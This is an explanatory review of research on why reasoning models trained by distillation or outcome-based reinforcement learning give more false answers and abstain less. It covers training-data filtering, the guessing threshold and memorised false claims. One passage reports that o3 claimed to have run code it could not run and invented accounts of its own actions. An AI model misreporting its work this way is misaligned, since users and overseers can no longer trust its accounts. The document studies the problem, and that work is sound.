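The test procedure may have made the drop look larger for s1.1. Kirichenko and colleagues added the words "Final Answer:" after the model's reasoning trace to prompt a response. That cue encourages a definite answer, and the non-reasoning counterpart did not receive it.

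An 8-billion-parameter Llama model classified each response as an abstention or not. Its classifications matched those of human annotators 88% of the time, but the responses in that check came from two models without reasoning training. Its instructions also included a label for whether the question called for abstention, which could have influenced its classifications. These flaws alone are unlikely to have caused drops of 20 and 28 points, but they make the exact figures uncertain.

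Both reasoning models learned by imitation, so the main comparison doesn't test whether RL has the same effect. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for an effect of RL in Tülu 3, a family of Llama-based models whose developers released a version after each training stage. The last stage was RL with checkable rewards, mostly for mathematics and following precise instructions. It lowered abstention recall from 53% to 51% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 67% to 66% in the 70-billion-parameter model. The Tülu models do not write long traces like those of R1 or s1.1, so these small declines may understate RL's effect on a full reasoning model.

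## What a small model learns from a larger model's reasoning

The distilled Llama model and s1.1 both abstained less often after being trained to imitate reasoning traces. What a student model learns from imitation depends on which traces the developer keeps and how the training scores the student's imitation. DeepSeek has published its training method in enough detail to examine both factors.

### How DeepSeek made its distilled models

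According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the traces came from an intermediate version of R1, saved after the first of its two rounds of RL. DeepSeek had already trained this version to reason in a conversational, first-person style because users found it more engaging. The company acknowledges that the style may lead users to trust the model more than is warranted.

The intermediate model generated several responses to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. A program checked some of the answers, and DeepSeek-V3 compared others with reference answers. DeepSeek also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 600,000 reasoning examples remained.

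The filter keeps only responses that match the reference answer, so it would have removed any that ended in "I don't know." The remaining reasoning examples therefore all show the teacher reaching a correct answer, and the student gets almost no training in abstaining.

DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions. It made these with the V3 pipeline and reused part of V3's fine-tuning data. For some tasks, it prompted V3 to write a chain of thought before answering. The students therefore learned to answer factual questions mainly from V3, which is not a reasoning model.

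The next table shows the mixture. The last column multiplies the number of examples by their average length.

| Subject | Examples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Programming | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |

General material makes up 22% of the examples but only 6% of the text. DeepSeek does not report how many of these examples are factual questions or how many contain an abstention.

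DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller models on the whole collection, going through it two or three times. The learning rate in the table controls how far each training step moves the parameters. It fell to a tenth of its initial value by the end of training.

| Distilled model | Starting model | Initial learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00010 |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.00008 |
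| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.00007 |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.00006 |
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00005 |
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.00002 |

No RL followed. DeepSeek reports the distilled models' results in mathematics, programming and science, but none on a test of factual recall.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama lost more accuracy on factual questions than the 70-billion-parameter one, but the difference in size may not be the only cause. DeepSeek trained the smaller model at two and a half times the learning rate and gave the larger one the advantage of starting from an instruction-tuned version.

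### What the training loss rewards

Developers fine-tune a student by minimising a loss, a number that is high when the student gives the teacher's text a low probability. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes the standard setting, in which the student learns from correct traces by the teacher. For a question q and a trace of ℓ tokens, the usual loss is

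L = −[log p(s₁ | q) + log p(s₂ | q, s₁) + … + log p(s_ℓ | q, s₁, …, s_ℓ₋₁)],

where s₁ is the first token of the trace and p is the probability the student gives to each token after seeing the question and everything the teacher wrote before it.

The training loss treats every token the same way, whether it is part of a line of algebra, a filler word or a person's birthplace. The student lowers the loss by making each token more probable, whether or not it had any basis for predicting the birthplace.

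Training can reduce the student's loss on a factual statement in a trace without teaching it the fact. Suppose a trace names the city where an obscure chemist was born. Before training, the student gives a 50% probability to words that would begin an admission of doubt and divides the rest evenly among 100 plausible cities. The correct city has a probability of 0.5%, which adds −ln 0.005, or about 5.3, to the loss. If training shifts all the probability from doubt evenly to the cities, the correct city's probability rises to 1% and its contribution to the loss falls to about 4.6. The student now always names a city, but it still gives all 100 the same probability.

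The student could lower its loss further by memorising specific facts in the teacher's traces, such as the name of a city. But in two or three passes through the data, most of these facts appear only a few times, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies appeared 100 to 1,000 times in training. The student therefore probably retains few of the rare facts.

### The knowledge gap

On the knowledge-gap account of hallucination in distilled models, a student picks up its teacher's confidence without the facts behind it.

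A hypothetical test of 100 questions shows the effect. The teacher knows the answers to 50 and abstains on the other 50. The student knows 10 of the teacher's 50 and none of the rest. The table compares three ways the student might respond.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| Student that copies the teacher's choice of when to answer | 10 | 40 | 50 | 80% |
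| Student that answers only what it knows | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0% |
| Student that always answers | 10 | 90 | 0 | 90% |

The copying student abstains on the same questions as its teacher, yet 40 of its 50 answers are false. A student that could answer 40 of those 50 questions correctly would make only 10 errors with the same abstentions. On this account, size matters because it affects the gap between the student's knowledge and the teacher's.

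The example assumes that the student can tell which new questions its teacher would have answered. It might infer this from a question's subject, for instance if the teacher usually answers questions about Nobel laureates and abstains on those about local officials. The student would then try to answer many questions that the teacher could answer but the student can't.

DeepSeek's reasoning examples are closer to the last row, because the filter left hardly any abstentions to copy. Training on them would reduce abstention even in a student with extensive stored knowledge. This could explain why the distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama abstained far less than its counterpart on AbstentionBench, even without a large gap in knowledge.

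### Early evidence from short answers

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument before reasoning models existed, in a talk at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2023. He said that fine-tuning a model on correct answers it hasn't already learned teaches it to make things up, and that fine-tuning it to say "I don't know" when it has learned the answer teaches it to withhold information. The people who write the examples can't see what the model has learned, so they can't reliably avoid either mistake. Schulman offered this as a reason to use reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts.

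A month later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) published *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's responses. Human raters often liked the models' responses as much as ChatGPT's, but targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap in factual knowledge. They had picked up ChatGPT's style much more readily than its accuracy. Schulman's argument predicts this result, but the study did not separate facts the models had already learned from new ones, so it can't show that unfamiliar facts caused the errors.

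Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) made that separation in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They repeatedly asked a version of Google's PaLM 2 about facts from Wikidata and sorted the facts by how reliably the model answered correctly. They then fine-tuned it on sets with different proportions of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and as it learned them, it began to give wrong answers to questions that its existing knowledge should have covered. Stopping training early avoided much of the damage. DeepSeek's two or three passes may therefore have been too few to cause this kind of harm.

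In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues found that when a fine-tuned model couldn't answer a question, its responses resembled those that the training data had paired with unfamiliar questions. If those examples gave definite answers, the model produced a plausible guess. When the researchers replaced the answers with "I don't know", it tended to abstain. This supports the central step of the knowledge-gap account more directly than Gekhman's result, because the researchers changed only the answers in the unfamiliar examples.

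None of this work tested long reasoning traces. Schulman presented an argument, Gudibande and colleagues used ordinary chatbot responses, and the two studies from 2024 focused on questions with short answers. In a trace, the model may state a dozen facts before it reaches an answer, doubting some and correcting others. This work does not show whether unfamiliar facts have the same effect in traces.

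### The same examples in a much larger model

DeepSeek also used its distillation data on a model as large as the teacher. In the third stage of R1's own training, it fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the same set of about 800,000 examples, again for two or three passes. It used the same initial learning rate as for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. If the examples harm a student only when it lacks the teacher's knowledge, they should not have harmed this model.

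Its accuracy on SimpleQA was 24.9%, compared with 20.1% for V3-Base, whereas the small Llama's accuracy fell in Yao and colleagues' study. This contrast fits the knowledge-gap account but could have other explanations. V3's ordinary chat version also scored 24.9%, so the gain over the base model may just reflect practice in answering questions. The two teams also used different prompts, and neither accuracy figure distinguishes false answers from abstentions.

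### Better medical answers with less accurate reasoning

A student model's final answers can improve while its reasoning becomes less factual. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions to medical exam questions. They tested the student on 1,273 new multiple-choice questions, then checked the individual steps of its reasoning.

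The training improved the student's results on the usual measures. Its accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% with one response per question, and from 74.7% to 84.4% with a majority vote over 64 responses. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.096 to 0.034. Its Brier score, which averages the squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one), fell from 0.158 to 0.106. Lower is better on both measures.

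Another language model, Kimi-K2.6, checked the reasoning, judging each step separately as correct, wrong or uncertain. It was told to ignore tone and fluency. Among the steps it judged either correct or wrong, the share of wrong steps rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. The teacher's share was 17.3%.

The percentage rose partly because the traces became shorter. After training, the student's average number of correct steps per question fell from about 5.6 to 3.2, while its average number of wrong steps rose from about 2.4 to 3.2. Even among questions that both versions answered correctly in the examined trace, the error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

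The student hedged about as much after training as before, even though it made more errors. Its score on the researchers' measure of hedging rose only from 0.40 to 0.42. Both before and after training, a hedged step was about 24 percentage points more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. A reader could therefore still use hedging to find the weaker claims within a trace, but not to tell that the whole trace had become less reliable.

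#### Why the answers improved

The exam offers only a few options, so a modest shift in how often the student picks each one can change its answer. By majority vote, training corrected 159 wrong answers and made 40 correct ones wrong. In 123 of the corrections, the right option had already been the student's second most frequent choice. Training mostly moved an answer the student could already produce into first place.

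A reasoning trace can be wrong in many more ways than its final answer, because it may also name symptoms, mechanisms and competing diagnoses. A correct answer does not show whether each of these claims is true. DeepSeek's filter for its own reasoning data has the same weakness, because it selects traces by their answers.

Jiang and colleagues also ruled out a simple version of the idea that the student chose an answer first and then wrote a justification for it. Before any reasoning, the distilled student gave its eventual answer an average probability of 64%, compared with 75% for the original model. It also settled on that answer later in the trace than the original model did.

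#### How reliable the audit is

The absolute error rates depend heavily on which language model judges the steps. With GLM-4-32B as the judge, the rate rose from 9.7% to 17.3%, and with Hunyuan-A13B it rose from 18.2% to 26.0%. These two judges left more than half of the steps undecided. If every undecided step counts as correct, the increases shrink to 1.6 and 0.25 points. Kimi-K2.6 left only about 9% undecided, and its increase stayed near 18 points however the undecided steps were counted.

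A clinical expert checked 150 steps without knowing which model had written each one, and found errors in 27.4% of the original model's steps, 40.7% of the distilled model's and 2.4% of the teacher's. The sample is small and only one person checked it, but the models rank in the same order. The gap also remained when the judge could not see the correct option, and when Kimi-K2.6 rewrote each model's steps in the other's style. The evidence that distillation increased the error rate is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase.

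#### What it implies about the knowledge gap

Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with other students and a weaker teacher. All the students in the table answered more exam questions correctly after training.

| Student | Teacher | Wrong steps before | Wrong steps after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | 30.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.5% | 37.9% |
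| Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.8% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.5% | 49.1% |

Two of these comparisons fit the account well. The weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, presumably had less knowledge that its student lacked, and it increased hallucination about half as much. But it belongs to the same family as its student and may write in a more similar style, which could have made it easier to imitate for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Among the Qwen students of the stronger teacher, hallucination increased much less in the two larger models than in the smallest, although the 32-billion model did slightly worse than the 14-billion one.

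A weaker student does not necessarily get worse with training. Mistral-7B had the lowest accuracy before training, yet its reasoning improved. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's examples gave it the basic competence at the task that it had lacked. After training, its error rate was nearly the same as Qwen3-8B's, so the two students may have changed in different directions mainly because they started at different levels.

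The audit's closest test of the account is a breakdown by how well the original student could answer each question. The student's error rate rose by 6.0 points on questions where its most frequent answer before imitation was right, by 10.9 points where the right answer was its second choice, and by 13.7 to 19.5 points where the right answer ranked lower or never appeared. Imitation thus did the most harm on questions the student was least able to answer. However, some of these groups are small, and choosing the right diagnosis is only a rough sign of knowing the facts in an explanation.

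Gaps in factual knowledge can't explain every kind of error. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate Qwen3-8B student on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that require few rare facts. The student's share of wrong steps still rose from 6.7% to 11.3%. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test with short explanations, the share fell slightly, from 9.2% to 8.6%.

### Students of deliberately misleading teachers

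A distilled student may also fail after finding the right answer. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) describe students that reached a correct result partway through a response, started an unnecessary check with words such as "Wait, let me verify", and switched to a wrong answer. When the researchers had the teacher continue the same partial responses, it kept the correct answer in 89% to 95% of cases. They attribute the students' error to instability caused by distillation rather than to missing knowledge.

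Those students came from teachers that Zhan and colleagues had deliberately made hard to distil, to show that a developer could protect its model from copying. They used RL to train Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B to write text to which a much smaller model would assign low probability, while keeping their accuracy. The teachers still answered well, but their students became much less accurate. On CSQA, a multiple-choice test of common-sense knowledge, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B fell from 74.4% to 26.3%.

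Zhan and colleagues examined only questions that a student had answered correctly by majority vote before distillation and got wrong afterwards. This also excluded failures that the knowledge-gap account describes, in which the student had never stored the fact, unless the student had guessed the answer before distillation. The 89% to 95% figure therefore shows that instability can cause errors, but not how often it does so in a normally distilled model.

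On factual questions, the same students more often gave fluent but false answers without recognising their uncertainty. Zhan and colleagues hypothesise that the teachers had learned to guess during RL and that distillation passed this tendency on to the students.

Student models that received ordinary SFT did not collapse. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions, Gemma-3-4B's score rose from 34.4% to 36.3% and Qwen3-1.7B's from 29.7% to 44.6%. These scores are weak evidence of how well the models recall rare facts, because recognising an answer in a list is easier than recalling a name without help.

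Even an unmodified teacher can give poor guidance when it scores text that the student has written, which is a different method from DeepSeek's. Zhan and colleagues compared correct and incorrect responses by Qwen3-1.7B to the same questions. On superGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, the training measure favoured an incorrect response on 65.6% of the questions with Qwen3-32B as the teacher and 59.7% with the smaller Qwen3-8B, so using a more capable teacher did not prevent the problem.

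### Testing the account on rare facts

Experiments by Gekhman, Kang and their colleagues support the knowledge-gap account well for short answers, while the support for reasoning traces is indirect. The medical audit found more false claims where the student was weaker, but it used multiple-choice exam questions, which gave the student little reason to abstain. Questions like those in SimpleQA, about a minor prizewinner or the founding year of a small town, would be a much stricter test.

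Similar errors could have at least two other causes. During training, a student model predicts each token from the teacher's preceding text, but in use it continues from its own. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection* argues that small deviations build up over a long trace until the student reaches situations that never occurred in training. This could produce false statements even about facts the student can otherwise state correctly. This buildup is unlikely to explain the whole medical result, because Jiang and colleagues found an increase of at least 10 points at every position in the trace, including the beginning.

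Distillation may also reduce how many facts a student learns. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) studied models of about one billion parameters in a late phase of pre-training. The students learned to match a teacher's probabilities for each token instead of copying finished traces. Standard versions of this method improved reasoning but worsened factual recall. The larger teachers recalled more facts than the student, so the teachers' lack of knowledge can't fully explain the loss. A student trained this way would have fewer facts to draw on, even if it hadn't learned to bluff.

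A decisive experiment would vary whether the small model knows the facts in the traces and keep everything else as similar as possible. Researchers could ask the model thousands of questions about rare facts, repeating each question many times, and sort the facts into those it can and can't recall. They could then train identical copies of the model on different sets of traces, matched for length and style.

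| Traces used for training | What the knowledge-gap account predicts on new questions |
|---|---|
| Correct answers about rare facts the student can recall | Little increase in false answers |
| Correct answers about rare facts the student can't recall | A large increase in false answers |
| Questions about the same unknown facts, ending in abstention | Fewer false answers and more abstentions |
| Mathematics without rare facts | Little change |

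The test would need to count correct answers, false answers and abstentions separately, on rare facts that appeared in none of the traces. If all four groups gave more false answers, the likely cause would be the act of imitating long traces. If the mathematics group did as badly as the group trained on unknown facts, that would be especially strong evidence against the account, because 92% of the text in DeepSeek's mixture is mathematics or programming.

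A method from *Beyond Imitation* (2026) could help locate the failures. It gives a student part of a teacher's correct trace and measures how often the student completes it correctly. For a question about a rare fact, researchers could stop the trace just before the teacher states the fact in one version and just after in another. A student that fails only in the first version lacks the fact, while one that fails in both can't use it properly.

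Repeating the experiment with several sizes from one model family would show how much size matters. The researchers would have to use the same learning rate throughout and check again which facts each student has stored, since a larger model will have stored more of them. If small and large students then gave false answers equally often about facts they had not stored, the small model's higher overall error rate would come from having stored fewer facts, not from a more harmful effect of training on the teacher's reasoning.

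## How rewards for correct answers encourage guessing

DeepSeek's filter left almost no abstentions in the traces that its distilled models imitated. Reinforcement learning on outcomes can also discourage abstention through its scoring alone.

### The guessing threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect to score

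p − k(1 − p)

by answering and 0 by abstaining. Answering pays only when p is greater than k/(1 + k).

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is zero. A guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, and a guess with no chance scores no worse. The next table shows what a model should do when it is 20% sure of its answer.

| Penalty k | Threshold | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
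|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 − 2.4 = −2.2 | Abstain |

The net score on AA-Omniscience uses k = 1. Jackson and colleagues suggested a half-point penalty for a later version, which would lower the threshold to one in three.

Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RL method from DeepSeek that compares several of the model's responses to the same question. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

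In a hypothetical example, a model gives ten responses to a question about an obscure prizewinner. Five abstain and five name someone, but only one name is right. With no penalty for errors, the right answer has an advantage of +3, while the four wrong names and five abstentions each have −0.33. The five attempts average +0.33, so training moves the model away from abstaining and towards naming someone. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong name, the attempts average −0.47 and the abstentions +0.47, so training moves the model towards abstaining.

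If a model answers a question five times, gives a wrong name each time, and isn't penalized for errors, every response earns 0 and training doesn't correct the false answers. A small model will meet more questions it can't answer than a large one will, so the same incentive can lead it to give more false answers.

In April 2025, the non-profit research lab Transluce proposed this incentive as one possible cause of o3's fabrications. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* reported that o3 often claimed to have run code that it had no means of running. Another hypothesis was that o3 no longer had access to its reasoning from earlier turns, and so made up an account when a user asked what it had done. Transluce could not test either idea because it had no access to o3's training.

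### Facts seen once, and tests that never reward abstaining

The best-known version of the argument appears in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. It has one part about pre-training and another about what happens afterwards.

If the pre-training text usually gives a date when it mentions a birthday, a model that fits the text well will also give a date, even for people whose birthdays were not in the text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so nearly all of the dates it gives for those people will be wrong.

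Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens from the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The statisticians Alan Turing and I. J. Good used the same idea to estimate how much a sample has missed. If many items turn up only once, many others probably did not turn up at all. So if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The formal bound for arbitrary facts of this kind is

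error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them that are one-off facts. E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, 364 for a birthday, and δ measures a particular kind of miscalibration. The bound holds with at least 99% probability, but it is weak for small training sets. With s at 20% and δ at 0, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million examples and about 19% for a billion.

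This bound does not include the number of parameters. A small model may also fail to retain facts that appeared several times in its training data, and the theory has a separate term for models that can't represent the right answers. Kalai and colleagues illustrate that term with the trigram models of the 1980s, which predicted each word from the previous two, so the paper does not estimate how much a modern model's size matters.

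Hallucination is avoidable despite the bound. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would be a poor model of language. Post-training could move a language model in that direction. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because developers tune their models to do well on tests that reward guessing. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine grade each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but its scoring guide may still rate an abstention below a passable answer with invented facts.

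They propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error, a penalty found by rearranging the threshold formula. A target of 75% requires a penalty of 3 points (the paper mistakenly prints 2). They want the main benchmarks to use this scoring, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside dozens of others that reward guessing.

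#### Objections

*Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, objects that the framework Kalai and Santosh Vempala first published in 2024 has no independent notion of truth. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper instead defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, but it assumes that the training text contains no errors, and real text contains many. Kalai and colleagues reply that errors in the text should only raise the error rate above their bound.

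The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter article *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* says the central idea of the OpenAI paper it discusses is not new. The paper acknowledges that its point about right-or-wrong grading has been made before, and presents its mathematics and its proposal to change the main benchmarks as the new contributions.

A more serious gap is that the paper contains no training experiment, so it doesn't show whether the incentive to guess changes real models. It proves that a model scores highest on a right-or-wrong test by never abstaining. But a developer can train with a different reward from the one its public benchmarks use, and OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions even though the usual benchmarks give no credit for abstaining.

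### Refusals before and after reinforcement learning

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every problem ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer.

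After training, all four models refused unanswerable questions less often. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal rate on a set of unanswerable word problems dropped from 30% to 8%. The other comparisons appear only in a chart, but according to the paper's summary, the largest falls were more than 80%. Most of the models rarely refused even before training, so their refusal rates could fall only slightly in absolute terms.

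Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. They had o3-mini create these by altering solvable problems. One original problem asks which number someone erased from a list of consecutive integers starting at 1, given the average of the rest. The altered version omits the starting number, so it has no unique answer. The model trained in the ordinary way assumed a list of 18 numbers and answered 37, while the one trained on the mixture pointed out the missing information and abstained.

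The table gives the results after ordinary RL and after RL with the 10% mixture.

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable mathematics | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
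| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |

A small change to the reward scheme restored refusals in the three larger models, but performance on the harder mathematics test fell somewhat. The smallest model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. Its size may be the reason, but it was also the only one that started from a specialised mathematics model.

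Unlike a penalty, mixing unanswerable problems into the training set leaves the reward for wrong answers at zero. It rewards abstention, but only on the unanswerable problems. Suppose a share u of the problems are unanswerable and a model can't tell which. Its average reward is u if it abstains and (1 − u)p if it answers, where p is its chance of being right on a solvable problem. Answering therefore has the higher average reward only when p exceeds u/(1 − u). That threshold is 11% when one in ten problems is unanswerable and 43% when three in ten are. When half are, the model gains nothing by answering. This helps explain why larger shares of unanswerable problems reduced accuracy on solvable ones, by about 11 points for Llama when the share was half. The models could evidently tell many of the problems apart, or the drop would have been much greater.

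Shi and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, even outside mathematics. The factual test contained only unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that refused every one would have scored 100%. The tests with answerable questions were all mathematical. Testing the models on ordinary questions about people, only some of which they could answer, would show whether they had learned to abstain selectively.

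### How a wrong answer survives training

Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval-QA cases that DeepSeek-V3 had judged correctly and R1 had not, and attributed most of R1's errors to a false step in its reasoning trace. A reward that depends only on the final answer does not directly correct such steps.

Their wider comparison of reasoning models with their counterparts is weaker evidence about RL, because four of the six reasoning models learned by imitation alone. Their mathematical account of how a reward of 1 or 0 affects a model during training is more useful.

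Let p again be the chance that a response is right. In the simplest form of RL, only rewarded responses change the model, so most attempts at a hard question have no effect and the occasional success has a large effect. The variance of these updates, divided by the square of their average, is (1 − p)/p. This ratio is 1 when half the responses are right and 99 when one in a hundred is, so learning on hard questions is erratic.

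Li and Ng add that a model has to keep trying varied answers to find the rare right ones, and many of the answers it tries will be false. This is closer to an assumption than a result, since their proof requires every unexplored answer to keep some minimum probability. Finally, they argue that a model can get stuck if it always gives the same wrong answer, because it never earns a reward and training does not move it away from that answer.

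A model that always abstained would be stuck in the same way, because it would also earn 0 every time. The analysis explains how a confident error can survive training, but the guessing threshold is still needed to explain why a model would come to prefer errors to abstentions.

### False statements in traces that end correctly

An outcome reward can also reinforce false claims when the final answer is correct. GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a response. If a response suggests that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts this, and ends with the correct answer, training makes the whole response more likely, including the sentence about Arizona.

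Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models learn such claims. They used GRPO to train six downloadable models on two sets of 3,609 questions each. For the set from TriviaQA, they started with finished models that had already been trained on much of the relevant knowledge. For the set from QuALITY, a reading test based on articles and short books, they started with base models and first trained them on the texts, as a developer might when adding specialist knowledge.

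For each training question that had both right and wrong responses, the researchers picked a response with a correct final answer. GPT-4.1-mini checked that response's reasoning trace against the source text or web pages, found a false claim, and wrote a multiple-choice question with the false claim and three plausible alternatives as the options. The researchers then put this question to the model being trained, using one version saved before training and eight saved during it.

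The memorisation score of a false claim h is

m(h) = average recall of h after training on it − recall of h just before,

where recall is 1 if the model picks the false claim and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the claim appears between the third and fourth saved versions. If the third version doesn't pick it and two of the five later ones do, the score is 2/5 − 0 = 0.4, or 40 points. Because the score averages over all the later versions, a claim that the model picks up and soon forgets adds little.

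For comparison, Atmakuru and Goyal collected false claims from the models' answers to questions not used in training. The table gives the average memorisation scores in percentage points.

| Model | QuALITY, reinforced claims | QuALITY, held-out claims | TriviaQA, reinforced claims | TriviaQA, held-out claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.85 | 0.89 | 3.19 | −0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.14 | 0.24 | 3.71 | −0.76 |
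| Qwen3-14B | 5.52 | 0.58 | 3.56 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.44 | 0.56 | 3.77 | −0.23 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 5.11 | −0.02 | 4.24 | 0.66 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.88 | 0.55 | 5.58 | 0.14 |

Recall of the reinforced claims rose by an average of 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 points for the held-out claims. The effect on any single claim is modest, roughly one extra false choice in every 20 questions, but the models had many such claims to learn from. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in their traces contained a false statement.

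#### Retractions, hard questions and abstention

On TriviaQA, claims that the model later retracted in the same trace had almost the same average score (about 3.8 points) as claims it did not retract (3.9). Trying an idea and abandoning it can lead to the right solution in mathematics, but in a factual trace the abandoned idea may be a false statement that training then makes easier to recall.

The models learned false claims most strongly from the hardest questions, possibly because GRPO gives rare correct answers more weight. If one response in a group of eight is right, its advantage is about 2.6. If seven are right, each of the seven has an advantage of only about 0.4. A rare correct answer therefore strengthens everything in its trace much more than a common one does, including any false claims. More factual questions are hard for small models, so they may be more exposed to this effect,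 although the study did not test that directly.

To measure abstention, Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one of the alternatives with "None of the above", which was then the correct choice. After training had reinforced a false claim, the models chose this option 7.23 percentage points less often on average. The largest drop was for Qwen3-30B-A3B on QuALITY, from 41.6% to 24.0%. Claims from questions outside the training set showed no consistent trend. Choosing "None of the above" is not quite the same as abstaining, though, since a model could choose it after working out the right answer.

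After a second pass through the training questions, the models also recalled the false claims about as often as when they first learned them. A common safeguard, a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, lowered the average QuALITY score by only 0.52 points.

#### How far the result reaches

Choosing a false statement from a list is much easier than producing it unprompted. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge this and report a second measure, the probability that the model assigns to the false claim after seeing the question. This also rose sharply once training had reinforced the claim. Neither measure shows how often the models would state these falsehoods to a user. The models' accuracy on test questions improved over the same training, by 3.2 points on TriviaQA and 8.9 on QuALITY after two passes.

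The models never trained on the questions behind the held-out claims, so some of the gap between these and the reinforced claims could come from repeated practice on a subject rather than from the reward. The mechanism also applies only when the RL stage includes factual questions, so it can't explain false statements about people from a model whose RL consisted only of mathematics and programming.

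The memorisation scores do not clearly decline with size. Among the three Qwen3 models, which have 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the 8-billion model scored highest on both tests. OLMoE scored highest overall, but it comes from a different family and has a different design from most of the others. The small models were no more prone to learn a given falsehood, but they wrote more falsehoods on TriviaQA. False claims appeared in 42% of Qwen3-4B's sentences, 32% of the 8-billion model's and 27% of the 14-billion model's.

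### Rewarding factual support

If the reward causes false claims, changing it should reduce them without weakening reasoning ability. Chen and colleagues got this result for long answers by rewarding precision. Other researchers have tried rewarding accurate statements of confidence, and two further experiments used rewards for factual accuracy in the reasoning trace.

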